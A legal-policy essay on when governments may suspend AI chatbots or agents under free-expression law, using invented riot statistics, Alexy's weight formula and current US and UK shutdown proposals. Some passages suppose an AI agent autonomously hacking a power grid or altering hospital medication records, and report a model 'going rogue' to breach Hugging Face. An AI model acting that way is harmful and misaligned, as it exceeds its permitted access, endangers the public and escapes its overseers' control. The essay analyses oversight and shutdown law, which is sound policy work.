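The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a company to notify users, as far as practicable, of an emergency order and how it might affect them. This duty would not cover informal requests, but a law on unrest could do so by requiring the provider to publish every category of answer it restricts at a government's request. Publication would also show how often officials used the power, which matters because a minister who would hesitate to switch off a chatbot that millions use might quietly order a new refusal every week.

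### The riot example in numbers

Suppose one million people use the chatbot on the third night of riots and each makes ten lawful requests, for a total of ten million. Five hundred of them also make a total of 2,000 harmful requests. Of these, 1,700 are for weapon instructions or calls to attack people, and 300 are for fake pictures of violence. Asking the chatbot to write a call to gather peacefully outside a police station does not count as harmful, so the screenshots that alarmed the officials might show a lawful request.

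Suppose also that the minister can show that public order requires stopping at least three-quarters of the harmful requests, or 1,500. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

| Measure | Harmful requests stopped | Lawful requests lost | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and corrections | 100 (5%) | 0 | A few people give up on making fakes |
| Refusing the harmful categories | 1,600 (80%) | 10,000 | The filter wrongly blocks one lawful request in 1,000 |
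| Suspending accounts | 800 (40%) | 4,000 | The provider keeps 400 people out, half of them by mistake |
| Limiting usage | 200 (10%) | 200,000 | The cap mainly affects heavy users |
| Disabling image generation | 300 (15%) | 500,000 | One lawful request in 20 is for an image |
| Restricting the affected cities | 1,000 (50%) | 3,000,000 | These cities have 30% of users, and some rioters use VPNs |
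| Going back to an earlier model | 100 (5%) | 1,000,000 | The earlier model fails at one lawful task in ten |
| Full suspension | 2,000 (100%) | 10,000,000 | Nobody can use the service |

Only refusals and a full suspension reach the target. Refusals block a thousandth as many lawful requests as a suspension does, so they are the least intrusive measure that meets the aim, and a full suspension fails the test. Even so, the filter blocks about six lawful requests for every harmful one, because lawful requests are much more common. If the minister needed to stop more than 80% of harmful requests, the provider could also suspend accounts. If that stopped 40% of the harmful requests the filter missed, the total stopped would rise to 1,760, and at most 4,000 more lawful requests would be blocked.

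The table counts only the harmful requests that this chatbot does not answer, but rioters can ask another one. If they get 90% of the blocked answers elsewhere, a full suspension keeps only 200 harmful requests from being answered, and refusals keep 160. Both figures are far below the minister's aim of 1,500. If the minister lowered the aim to, say, 150, refusals would achieve that too.

The case for refusals depends mainly on how well the filter works. If rioters quickly find ways round it and it stops only 30% of harmful requests, adding account suspensions raises the total to 58%. A full suspension would then be the only measure in the table to stop at least three-quarters of harmful requests, and only if few rioters switched to another service. A court would still have to weigh 2,000 harmful requests against ten million lawful ones.

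Before considering a suspension, the minister should therefore ask the provider to test the filter. The provider could run it on the wording that police have found on suspects' phones and on a large sample of ordinary requests. Within hours, the minister would know roughly how much misuse the filter catches and how many lawful questions it blocks.

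## Does the test work when the danger comes from the AI system itself?

Refusals, account bans and the other alternatives to suspension mostly address what people ask a chatbot to do. They are little help against an AI agent that breaks into a power company's control systems on its own. Suppose an agent running on the same service as the chatbot did this during riots and cut power to half a city by opening circuit breakers. A filter that blocks questions about petrol bombs would not have prevented the blackout.

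The example is hypothetical but not far-fetched. The attacks on Germany's power grid around the start of September were low-tech physical sabotage, as Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) points out. But Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026) reported that AI's ability to attack such infrastructure is improving. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and reached internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

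### A standard written for speakers

Under La Rue's incitement standard for national security cases, the speaker must intend to incite imminent violence, the words must be likely to incite it, and the connection between the words and the violence must be direct and immediate. He took this standard from ARTICLE 19's *Johannesburg Principles on National Security, Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (1996). ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation named after the article, convened the experts who adopted the principles in 1995. According to Media Defence, the principles do not bind states, but UN Special Rapporteurs often cite them.

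The experts wrote the standard to limit when a state may punish expression, and La Rue applied it to restrictions in general. Requiring intent makes sense before sending a speaker to prison, but less sense when the government only wants to stop something dangerous.

A man who tells a crowd holding petrol bombs to burn down the police station immediately would probably meet all three conditions, but a columnist who writes that the police brought the riots on themselves would not. A judge distinguishes the two by looking at what each speaker wanted and what the audience was likely to do.

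The agent in the power company's systems sends commands to a machine, not to an audience, and the lights go out. Those commands are text, but so are a human hacker's, and nobody would treat those as incitement. Some malfunctions involve no violence, such as when an agent changes the doses in a hospital's medication records.

Intent is just as hard to apply. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. If the provider did not want the harm and the users knew nothing about it, the government has no human intent to prove. It could try to prove the agent's intent, but researchers disagree about whether an AI system has any. A court that applied the standard literally would have to leave the agent running.

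A dangerous capability fits the standard even less well. Suppose tests show that a model could take over a power company's control systems, though it has never done so. There is no harmful expression to examine, no harm is imminent, and the model is equally capable with or without unrest. The government may still have a good reason to act, as it might with a faulty dam that has not yet burst.

In paragraph 35 of its general comment, the UN Human Rights Committee expects the state to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, but it does not require intent or violence. It drew this requirement from *Shin v. Republic of Korea*, a case about a painting. During the blackout, the expression at stake comes from millions of people asking about homework, recipes and safe streets. Their questions are unrelated to the circuit breakers, so the state would fail to show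 the connection, however strong its evidence against the agent.

Article 19(3) itself is less demanding. It requires a restriction to be necessary to protect public order or another listed interest, but its text contains no requirement that the restricted expression be the source of the danger. If firefighters evacuate a newspaper's office because of a gas leak, they interrupt the newspaper although no article caused the leak. A court could sensibly ask whether the evacuation was necessary and whether it lasted too long. So judges can still apply the rest of the three-part test when an AI system malfunctions, even though the incitement standard and the required connection between the expression and the danger do not work in that case.

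### Proving a danger that has no precedent

The state must also show that a restriction is necessary. This may be feasible during the blackout, because the power company's logs should contain the commands and the provider's records should identify which agent sent them. It is much harder before any harm has occurred.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). If that is right, an official who wanted to restrict the models involved a month earlier, in case they broke out of a test and attacked another company, could not have cited a previous case.

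Officials can gather evidence about a danger even if it is unprecedented. They could have a model attack a replica of a power company's control system a hundred times and count the successes. They could also check the records of deployed agents for near misses. But they could not infer from, say, a 30% success rate on a replica how likely an agent is to attempt a real attack, and in the worst cases they would have conclusive proof only once the disaster happened.

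If a government must meet a strict standard of proof before suspending a service, the service stays on whenever the evidence is uncertain. That is usually right for speech, because governments that silence people without good evidence do lasting damage to public debate, but it is less clearly right for an AI system that might cause a nationwide power cut.

### Putting uncertainty into the balance

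The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has tried to make room for doubtful evidence within proportionality. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, sets out a "weight formula" for the last stage of the test, balancing, which comes after a court has checked that the measure would work and that no milder one would do. With *e* for expression and *s* for safety, it reads:

$$W_{e,s} = \frac{I_e \times W_e \times R_e}{I_s \times W_s \times R_s}$$

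- *I* is the seriousness of the harm to each side. For expression, that is the harm from the suspension, and for safety, the harm from going without one. A light harm counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4.
- *W* on the right-hand side is the weight each principle has in the abstract. The right to life, for instance, weighs more than the general freedom to do as one likes. If the two weights are equal, they cancel out.
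- *R* is the reliability of the assumptions behind each side's claim. It is 1 if they are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false.

The suspension is disproportionate if the result is above 1, because expression then outweighs safety, and proportionate if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, which Alexy leaves to discretion. Under Article 19(3), a tie should probably be decided in the users' favor, since the state bears the burden of proof.

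Suppose the minister wants to suspend the whole service because the agent seems to be causing the blackout, but the power company's logs are incomplete. Users can switch to rival chatbots, so the interference with expression is moderate (2). A long blackout would be serious (4). Users will certainly lose the service (1), but the evidence against the agent is only plausible (1/2). With equal abstract weights, the result is (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1, a tie.

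If complete logs confirm that the agent is responsible, the result falls to 2 ÷ 4 = 1/2 and the minister may suspend the service. If the only evidence is an anonymous tip that nobody can rule out, the result rises to 2 ÷ (4 × 1/4) = 2 and the minister may not suspend it. Only the evidence differs across the three versions.

The same calculation works for narrower and broader measures:

| Evidence against the agent | Disable AI agents only (light interference) | Suspend the whole service (moderate) | Block every chatbot in the country (serious) |
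|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Plausible | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Not evidently false | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If ties go to the users, a minister with plausible evidence could disable agents but do nothing harsher. The general rule is that a heavier interference with a right requires greater certainty, which Alexy calls the "epistemic law of balancing".

Courts sometimes accept uncertain evidence. Alexy discusses a German judgment that upheld a ban on cannabis products even though the judges thought the legislature's factual assumptions were no better than "maintainable", which corresponds to 1/2. He concludes that they must have seen the ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty, since evidence of that quality could not have justified a serious one.

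Alexy's *Principios formales* (2014) later divided reliability into two factors, one for assumptions of fact and one for assumptions about norms. If both receive the lowest grade, a reason keeps only 1/16 of its weight. The second factor matters for AI because no court has settled whether using a chatbot is protected expression. If judges found it only plausible that it is, *R* on the users' side would drop to 1/2, and plausible evidence against the agent would be enough to suspend the whole service.

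*Alexy's Theory of Proportionality* warns that people can choose whichever numbers in the formula give the result they want. In the example above, a minister would turn a tie into permission by calling the suspension a "light" interference. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that the theory only partly describes how Germany's constitutional court decides cases, and fits badly where the court finds a statute unconstitutional. Nobody should expect the formula to make the decision, but it is still useful for showing which judgement the decision depends on.

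The formula is also limited for catastrophic risks because, on the simple scale, a blackout that kills ten people and one that kills a hundred thousand may both count as 4. It has no separate term for probability, which is different from the quality of the evidence. Officials might, for example, have excellent evidence that the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand.

### Expected loss and precaution

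An expected-loss calculation uses the probability directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending the service for a day would cost its users the equivalent of £20 million, including the value of the information they could not get. An attack on the grid would cost £4 billion, and a suspension would have a 50% chance of preventing it. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of an attack that day is above 1%, because at 1% it prevents an expected loss of £20 million (half of 1% of £4 billion), which equals its cost. If the chance is 5%, the suspension prevents an expected loss of £100 million. If it is 0.1%, the figure is only £2 million, so the service should stay on.

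Under a precautionary rule, officials may act against a credible threat of serious or irreversible harm without waiting for full proof. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a mild version, limited to cost-effective measures. A stricter version keeps the service off until someone shows that it is safe.

The two approaches give different answers when a catastrophe is possible but unlikely. If the probability is 0.1%, the strict precautionary rule would keep the service off and the expected-loss calculation would leave it on. The calculation can also favour suspension when a rule reserved for catastrophes would not apply. For example, a fault might be certain to cause £30 million of small payment errors in a day, all of which a suspension would prevent.

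Experts' estimates of the probability of an unprecedented danger might range from 0.1% to 5%, on both sides of the 1% threshold. The result then depends on which estimate is used, and a minister who already wants to suspend the service will choose a high one. It also depends on the size of the assumed loss. If officials imagine a £4 trillion disaster, the threshold falls to one in 100,000, and it would be hard to show that any speculative danger was below that. Under Article 19(3), users get the benefit of this doubt, which strict precaution would resolve against them.

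Suspending AI models as a precaution could also be dangerous. Hugging Face detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI. If a government had switched off the models the company's defenders were using, the attacker might have got further. A rule against taking any small chance of catastrophe could then forbid both leaving the models on and switching them off.

A short, mild suspension avoids some of these problems. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that proportionality readily allows a temporary suspension with minimal impact when it would prevent extreme harm, until someone finds another way to do so. The paper is about the rights that AI systems might have one day, and a pause that barely affects a system may seriously affect its users. But the same reasoning can apply to users if the pause is mild for them too, for example if the provider disables agents for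 12 hours and leaves the chatbot running.

The standard of evidence could then rise over time. Plausible evidence might justify the first day of a suspension, but the government would need reliable evidence to extend it. This follows from Alexy's epistemic law, since a suspension interferes more with expression the longer it lasts.

### Epidemics, recalls and grounded aircraft

A supporter of one test for every suspension could reply that the proportionality test can already handle uncertain dangers. In November 2021, Germany's constitutional court upheld pandemic curfews and limits on social contact although scientists were unsure how well they worked. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of a second crash and long before the investigation was complete. Companies recall food because it may be contaminated. None of these decisions required proof of incitement.

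These examples show that a government can respect proportionality without being certain. But they involve the ordinary version of the principle, or product safety law, not the stricter version that protects speech. Grounding an aircraft does not stop critics from speaking. The evidence about the 737 MAX was also unusually public, because two nearly new planes had crashed and killed 346 people. Evidence that an AI agent has malfunctioned may exist only in a provider's logs or a classified report.

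The stricter version exists because governments have often cited security dishonestly. Callamard (2016) notes that governments have frequently invoked national security and counter-terrorism to justify excessive limits on expression. La Rue found that states defend some laws as security measures and then use them to censor content they dislike.

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, sees the same danger in the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models. It warns that export controls are now a standing tool that an administration could use against any inconvenient company, "with no requirement to demonstrate actual harm". The institute also opposed the directive on several other grounds, and nobody has proved that the directive was retaliation. But its warning does not depend on what officials intended in June, because if one government may suspend a service over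 an unproven danger, the next government may do so too, whatever its motives.

A lower standard of proof helps dishonest governments as well as honest ones, so it is easier to accept if someone independent can check the government's claim. After a food recall, a second laboratory can test another sample. The AI equivalent would be to give outside experts the agent's logs and let them try to reproduce the fault. If a government refuses, a court has good reason to hold it to the stricter standard.

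### Three standards and a suspicious order

Engineers already use a different standard for industrial emergencies. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji) describes safety systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions, without anyone having to establish what the operator intended. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American agencies take a similar approach to AI agents, listing ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

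A legal standard for AI safety incidents could work the same way. The government would have to identify a fault and show that it was causing serious harm or was about to. It could then order the provider to stop the system until the fault was fixed. Some triggers in the US AI Kill Switch Act are of this kind.

There are at least three ways to combine such a standard with Article 19(3):

- **One test for everything.** Every suspension has to pass the Article 19(3) test in full, whatever the danger is.
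- **Separate standards.** The safety-incident standard governs system failures, and Article 19(3) governs only measures aimed at what users say.
- **A safety standard with an outer limit.** A fault can justify a suspension without any connection to users' speech, but the suspension must also be proportionate to the expression that users lose.

Suppose protesters are using a chatbot to translate leaflets and plan routes for peaceful marches in three cities on Saturday. Earlier in the week, an AI agent on the same service got into a power company's test server but did no damage. On Friday the government cites this incident and orders the provider to suspend the whole service in those cities until Monday.

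The case is difficult because the fault is real. But the agents have the same fault in every other city, and the chatbot's answers are unrelated to it. The order also ends after the march, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault.

Under a single test, the order rightly fails because the government cannot connect the protesters' expression with the threat to the power company. If the agent were shutting down real substations on Friday night, the same reasoning would still protect the service, and few judges would accept that. They would probably relax the required connection, and later governments could then cite the relaxed version in cases about leaflets and social media posts. A single test could therefore weaken the protection of ordinary speech.

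Separate standards would let the government stop the attack on the substations. But they would also make Friday's order much easier to defend, because the government could call it a safety measure and point to a genuine fault. The protesters would then have to show that the order was really aimed at their speech. The Johannesburg Principles would support them, since they require a security restriction to have the "genuine purpose and demonstrable effect" of protecting national security, and they rule out suppressing industrial unrest as a purpose. But motives are hard to prove when the government holds the documents. The protesters would have a better chance if the safety standard allowed the government to stop only the faulty part of a service.

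With an outer limit, judges could accept that the fault was real and still ask why the order covered the chatbot, why it applied in only three cities and why it ended on Monday. Disabling agents everywhere until someone had fixed the fault would have dealt with the danger better and let people keep using the chatbot to plan the march. The order would fail without anyone having to prove a motive. This fits the UN Human Rights Committee's general rule that a restriction must be "directly related to the specific need" behind it. If an agent were attacking substations, the government could order all agents stopped immediately. It could suspend the whole service only if the provider could not separate the agents from the chatbot.

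A careful government could still evade the outer limit. It might disable only the agents, nationwide for one weekend, because it knows that protest groups use them to post updates and collect donations. If the fault is real and serious, a court would probably uphold the order, and perhaps it should, since the agents would be just as dangerous whatever the government's motives. The order would still violate the Johannesburg Principles because it lacks a genuine purpose, but the protesters would again have to prove what officials were thinking.

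The limit would also achieve little if judges used it only to strike down absurdly excessive orders, because Friday's order might then survive. To prevent that, the state would have to bear the same burden of proof as under Article 19(3) on everything except the connection between expression and threat.

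## Who could decide in time, and who could challenge the decision?

An outer limit on suspensions protects users only if someone other than the minister applies it. La Rue's 2011 report called for a court, or a body free of political and commercial influence, to decide before a restriction takes effect. That requirement is reasonable for a dispute about a web page but much harder to meet when an AI agent is opening circuit breakers.

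### Can a judge come first?

La Rue's report says a state that wants a company to block something should first get an order from a court or independent body, and should explain the reason on the blocked page. Companies should wait for a judge to intervene before restricting content, restrict only the content involved, tell users what they have done, and let users appeal both to the company and to a court. They should also warn users beforehand, "if possible". Those words apply only to the warning so, read literally, the report allows no restriction until a judge has considered it, however urgent the danger.

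Nobody can hold a hearing while an agent is blacking out a city, but the provider can stop its own agent without an order and would usually want to. The power company could phone the provider, and a judge could decide a few hours later whether the state may keep the agent off. If the provider refuses or nobody can reach it, an official has to act first and go to the judge afterwards. Parliament can still decide in advance which judge to call, what the official must write down and how soon the hearing must take place.

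Riots leave more time, because by the third night the minister has had two days to prepare an application. In many countries a duty judge can approve an urgent search warrant by phone at night, and the provider's lawyer could join such a call. Even in June 2026, officials had known about the Fable 5 jailbreak for about a day before they issued the directive.

A government may also claim more urgency than its own conduct supports. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) concerned the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label rather than a suspended service. But the judge had to decide whether officials could skip the process that the US Constitution normally requires before the government takes something away. She found that they had shown no urgency to justify skipping it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic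 three days to accept his terms, which was enough time to hear the company's side. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum, and two of the three actions Anthropic challenged came before it.

A judge reviewing a chatbot suspension could likewise check when officials first learned of the danger, what they did between then and the order, and whether they wrote down their reasons before or after issuing it.

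### What the American and British proposals offer

Neither the US AI Kill Switch Act nor NC12, an amendment the British government rejected, requires independent approval before a shutdown. Rasser proposes an independent agency that would review the danger before issuing a temporary order.

| | US bill | NC12 | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check before the order | None | None | The agency takes up to 72 hours to check the claimed danger |
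| Notice to users | The company tells them about the order, as far as practicable | None | Unclassified findings |
| Challenge by the company | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | To the High Court, against enforcement measures | Judicial review |
| Challenge by users | None | None in the clause | Not specified |
| End date | None | None | The order lapses if the agency misses its deadlines |
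| Explanation | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Report to Parliament within seven days, then a debate | Written decision within 30 days |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary of Homeland Security and must keep the service off while it waits for an answer. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. If the order came on a Friday night and the company petitioned on Sunday night, the petition could fail without a reply the following Friday, when most riots would be over. The company could apparently go straight to court, because the bill doesn't require it to petition the Secretary first, but the bill sets no deadline for the judges.

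The bill guarantees the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before a fine, but not before a shutdown. That is backwards if the concern is lasting harm, because the government can refund a fine but cannot undo users' loss of service during a shutdown. The bill does require the company to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of how the system was running, which would let experts check later whether the Secretary was right to order the shutdown.

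The notice to users need not explain why the Secretary acted. A user could try to sue under general administrative law, as Legion LegalTech did over the June directive. The government would probably reply that Congress meant the company's route to court to be the only one.

NC12 is better on explanation because it requires the Secretary of State to lay the reasons before Parliament within a week and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Oddly, though, the right to written notice and a High Court application covers the measures a minister may take when someone has broken the rules or may be about to, such as closing premises. A data centre that obeyed the shutdown direction at once would have no right to either under this part of the clause.

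It could still seek ordinary judicial review, which in England is open to anyone with a "sufficient interest" in the decision. Users might qualify, so they could be better placed in Britain than under the American bill, even though NC12 never mentions them. Where an application to the High Court is available, the judge may vary or cancel the requirements and order compensation.

### Two hundred days

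The American bill sends companies to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how long that can take. Hickey (2026) reported in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the company petitioned the court on 9 March under a law with the same 60-day limit as the bill. The judges refused to suspend the supply chain risk label on 8 April, heard the case on 19 May and ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, 200 days after the petition, even though the court had agreed to expedite the case.

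An early request for a stay, which would put an order on hold, would therefore matter more than the final ruling. Under the court's test, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges consider how likely the challenger is to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and where the public interest lies, including any harm to the government. In Anthropic's case, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by MeriTalk) against the military's access to AI during a war.

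When a chatbot has millions of users, the public interest gives judges a reason to consider those users. But if only the company may petition, most of the evidence will be about the company's losses. The court also needs evidence about people who could not find out which streets were safe.

Judges may be reluctant to intervene anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three appeals judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth's decision at all.

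### Making an order expire

The simplest safeguard is an end date, because it works even if every judge is slow or deferential. Suppose the minister may suspend a chatbot for up to 12 hours without a judge's approval, but no longer. An order issued at 9 pm on Friday would lapse at 9 am on Saturday unless a judge had approved an extension.

Riots mostly happen at night, so a minister could issue a new 12-hour order every evening without ever going to court. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid a second order on the same facts without a court's approval. If the system itself is faulty, an order may expire before the fault is fixed, but the provider would rarely want to restart a faulty agent, and if it did, the government could return to court with better evidence.

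American law has a model for judicial confirmation. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a film censor must, within a short, fixed period, either allow a film or go to court and prove that it is unprotected. The court must then decide promptly. Applied to a suspended chatbot, this rule would require the government to go to court and prove its case, whereas the House bill requires the company to start the case.

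But a fast hearing can become a formality. A judge woken at midnight and shown a classified summary will find it hard to refuse, particularly if nobody argues the other side. The law could provide for a security-cleared lawyer to represent users, and require a fuller hearing two days later at which the judge considers the case afresh.

Rasser's deadlines are too long for unrest. A 72-hour review would have ended after the third night of riots, and the written decision could have come up to 30 days later. The June directive lasted 18 days, so the government could have lifted it without writing the decision. His timetable makes more sense for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, where the main difficulty is technical. For riots, deadlines of 12 hours and then two days would be closer to right.

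### Who can check the government's claim?

Judges usually can't tell from affidavits whether an AI system is dangerous. Notice & Comment, a law blog, reports that the appeals judges pressed both sides on the "black box" nature of Anthropic's model. They later accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A month earlier, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had noted that the government conceded the technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

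The two cases concerned different rules, so both courts could be right about the law. But whether a provider could sabotage a model unnoticed is partly a technical question that independent experts with security clearance could have tested for both courts. In the riot case, such experts could repeat the provider's test of its filter.

Rasser responds to the objection that nobody can examine a frontier model in 72 hours by noting that reviewers would check one specific claim against test results they already hold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 model evaluations, but it is part of the Commerce Department, and its leaders serve at the commerce secretary's pleasure. According to the law firm Steptoe, Commerce's own AI lab tested Anthropic's new filter before the department lifted its June order. The department was therefore checking the basis of its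 own order, even if the tests were excellent. An assessor should answer to the court, or to an agency with fixed terms and its own budget, as Rasser proposes.

Publishing the evidence after a suspension mainly protects users in future ones, because a minister who expects to publish it has a reason not to exaggerate it. It comes too late to help people who have already lost the service. The government could withhold the details of a working exploit and still publish when it learned of the danger, which milder measures it tried and how many people lost access. Under the US bill, by contrast, freedom-of-information laws would not cover non-public information that companies submit. That may encourage companies to be frank, but it could leave outsiders unable to check the official account.

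Users also need the right to sue. Legion's complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), relied on a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Someone with a free account has a weaker contract and much less money for lawyers. The right to sue may not be enough either, since a French judge refused urgent relief over TikTok because the applicants had not shown that the block had immediate effects on them. A law could let a users' organisation sue on everyone's behalf, and could presume that losing a widely used service is a real harm. This would lead to more litigation during an emergency, but the court could limit it by hearing all the challenges together.

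### Users in other countries

When a provider stops inference worldwide on one government's order, most of the people affected may live abroad. Article 2(1) of the ICCPR requires each state to respect and ensure the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". States and UN bodies disagree about whether a person must meet both conditions or only one.

The United States has long argued that both conditions must apply, so it owes nothing under the treaty to people outside its territory. In its general comment No. 31 of 2004, the Human Rights Committee takes the broader view that a state owes these duties to anyone within its power or effective control, even abroad. The International Court of Justice also held that year that the Covenant can apply to a state's actions outside its territory.

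| Person cut off by a US order | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| An American in Ohio | Protected | Protected |
| A Canadian engineer working in California | Protected | Protected |
| A Canadian developer in Toronto | Not protected | Protected only if control over the service counts as power over the user |
| An American living in Toronto | Not protected | The same question arises |

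Neither reading depends on nationality, so even the narrow one protects many of the people affected by the June directive, which singled out foreigners. It is uncertain whether Legion's developers in Canada are protected.

The narrow reading fits the word "and" better, but it has an ugly result. A government could cut off every foreign user of a service, spare its own residents, and owe the foreigners no justification under the treaty. The broad reading avoids this only by stretching the idea of control. The Committee developed its reading in cases about kidnapping and detention, in which the state physically held someone. A government that has a server switched off controls the service but leaves its users free to go elsewhere.

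The best argument for including foreign users comes from the Human Rights Committee's 2018 comment on the right to life, which extends a state's duty to people abroad whose lives its actions affect directly and foreseeably. Cutting off a foreign user has a direct and entirely foreseeable effect on that person. But the comment concerns the right to life, and applying the same rule to expression would be a considerable step. Article 19's phrase "regardless of frontiers" helps only a little, because it does not specify which state owes the duty.

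Since a worldwide shutdown usually affects people at home too, the disagreement is mostly about whether losses to people abroad count in the proportionality test. A suspension statute could settle this without waiting for the treaty bodies. It could limit each order to the country where the danger is, unless the fault is in the model itself. That limit would almost always be possible for riots.

### When the company makes the decision

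Article 19(3) binds states, so if a provider decides on its own to switch off its chatbot during riots, users cannot invoke the three-part test against the provider.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, partly fill this gap. They rest on a framework that La Rue summarised in his report. Under it, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should take care not to infringe rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. A provider following the principles would work out who depends on the chatbot before withdrawing it, warn them and hear complaints. But the principles are not binding, so a user who gets no warning can't sue for a breach of them.

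OpenAI and Anthropic both reported voluntary pauses in 2026. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Neither decision withdrew a model the public was already using, so the effect on expression was small. It would also be perverse to read a free-expression treaty as forcing a company to release something it considers unsafe.

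A government may be behind a decision that looks private, though. David Sacks says the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before the June order. If Anthropic had agreed, users would have lost the same model, and Legion would have had no order to challenge. The order also ended through negotiation, and Steptoe reports that Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. These promises may be sensible, but customers had no say in them and have no obvious way to contest them.

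Hegseth's February ultimatum was a plainer case of pressure. He told Anthropic that if it kept its limits on military use, he would either label it a risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without those limits. A company facing threats like these might well switch off a chatbot if an official phoned and asked.

La Rue said that states should never delegate censorship to companies, and that courts should not punish a company for refusing to infringe people's rights. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it ruled that social media users who complained of government pressure on platforms lacked standing to sue, because they had not shown that officials caused the platforms'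 decisions or were likely to cause new ones.

Chatbot users would face the same problem, since the evidence would be in phone records they cannot see. Requiring officials to put every request in writing and the provider to keep a copy would help more than a right to sue. Officials could still give urgent warnings by phone, with a written record the next morning. If the provider was free to refuse a request and officials hinted at no penalty, the suspension could remain a private decision. If officials threatened the company with a criminal investigation or the loss of a contract, a court should treat the suspension as an act of the state and apply the three-part test.

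### What dependent users need before the service stops

A hospital needs to know before unrest begins whether it can work without its AI service. Suppose nurses use the service to translate what patients say, and an agent on the same service updates medication records. The hospital should have access to a phone interpreter and a tested procedure for entering records by hand. The agent is the more urgent concern, because stopping it halfway through an update could leave one chart with the new dose and another with the old one. Unless the agent is malfunctioning, the provider should let it finish the current task or tell staff exactly where it stopped.

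If the danger comes from what rioters are asking the AI, it would be better still to exempt hospitals that the provider has approved in advance. The California court's order describes a small example of what can happen without such an exemption. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to adjust the model, but an emergency room could not wait for such adjustments.

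Businesses mostly need time and their data. During the Pentagon dispute, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it preferred another supplier. Anthropic's customers got no such help in June. Even a few hours' notice would let a company save its files and switch to another model, although rioters could use the same hours to save instructions. If that risk is serious, the provider could stop new requests immediately and let users download existing conversations, after removing any that contain dangerous material.

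Disabled users may have the fewest alternatives during a suspension. A blind man who relies on a chatbot to describe the street in front of him would lose part of his ability to get home, and a rival app may not work with his screen reader. La Rue noted that disabled people often face barriers to meaningful internet use, and he asked states to support their access. The UN disability convention requires its parties to protect disabled people in situations of risk. Before approving a suspension, a judge could ask whether the provider can keep image description and speech functions running. If it can't, the government should have a staffed phone line ready before the order takes effect.
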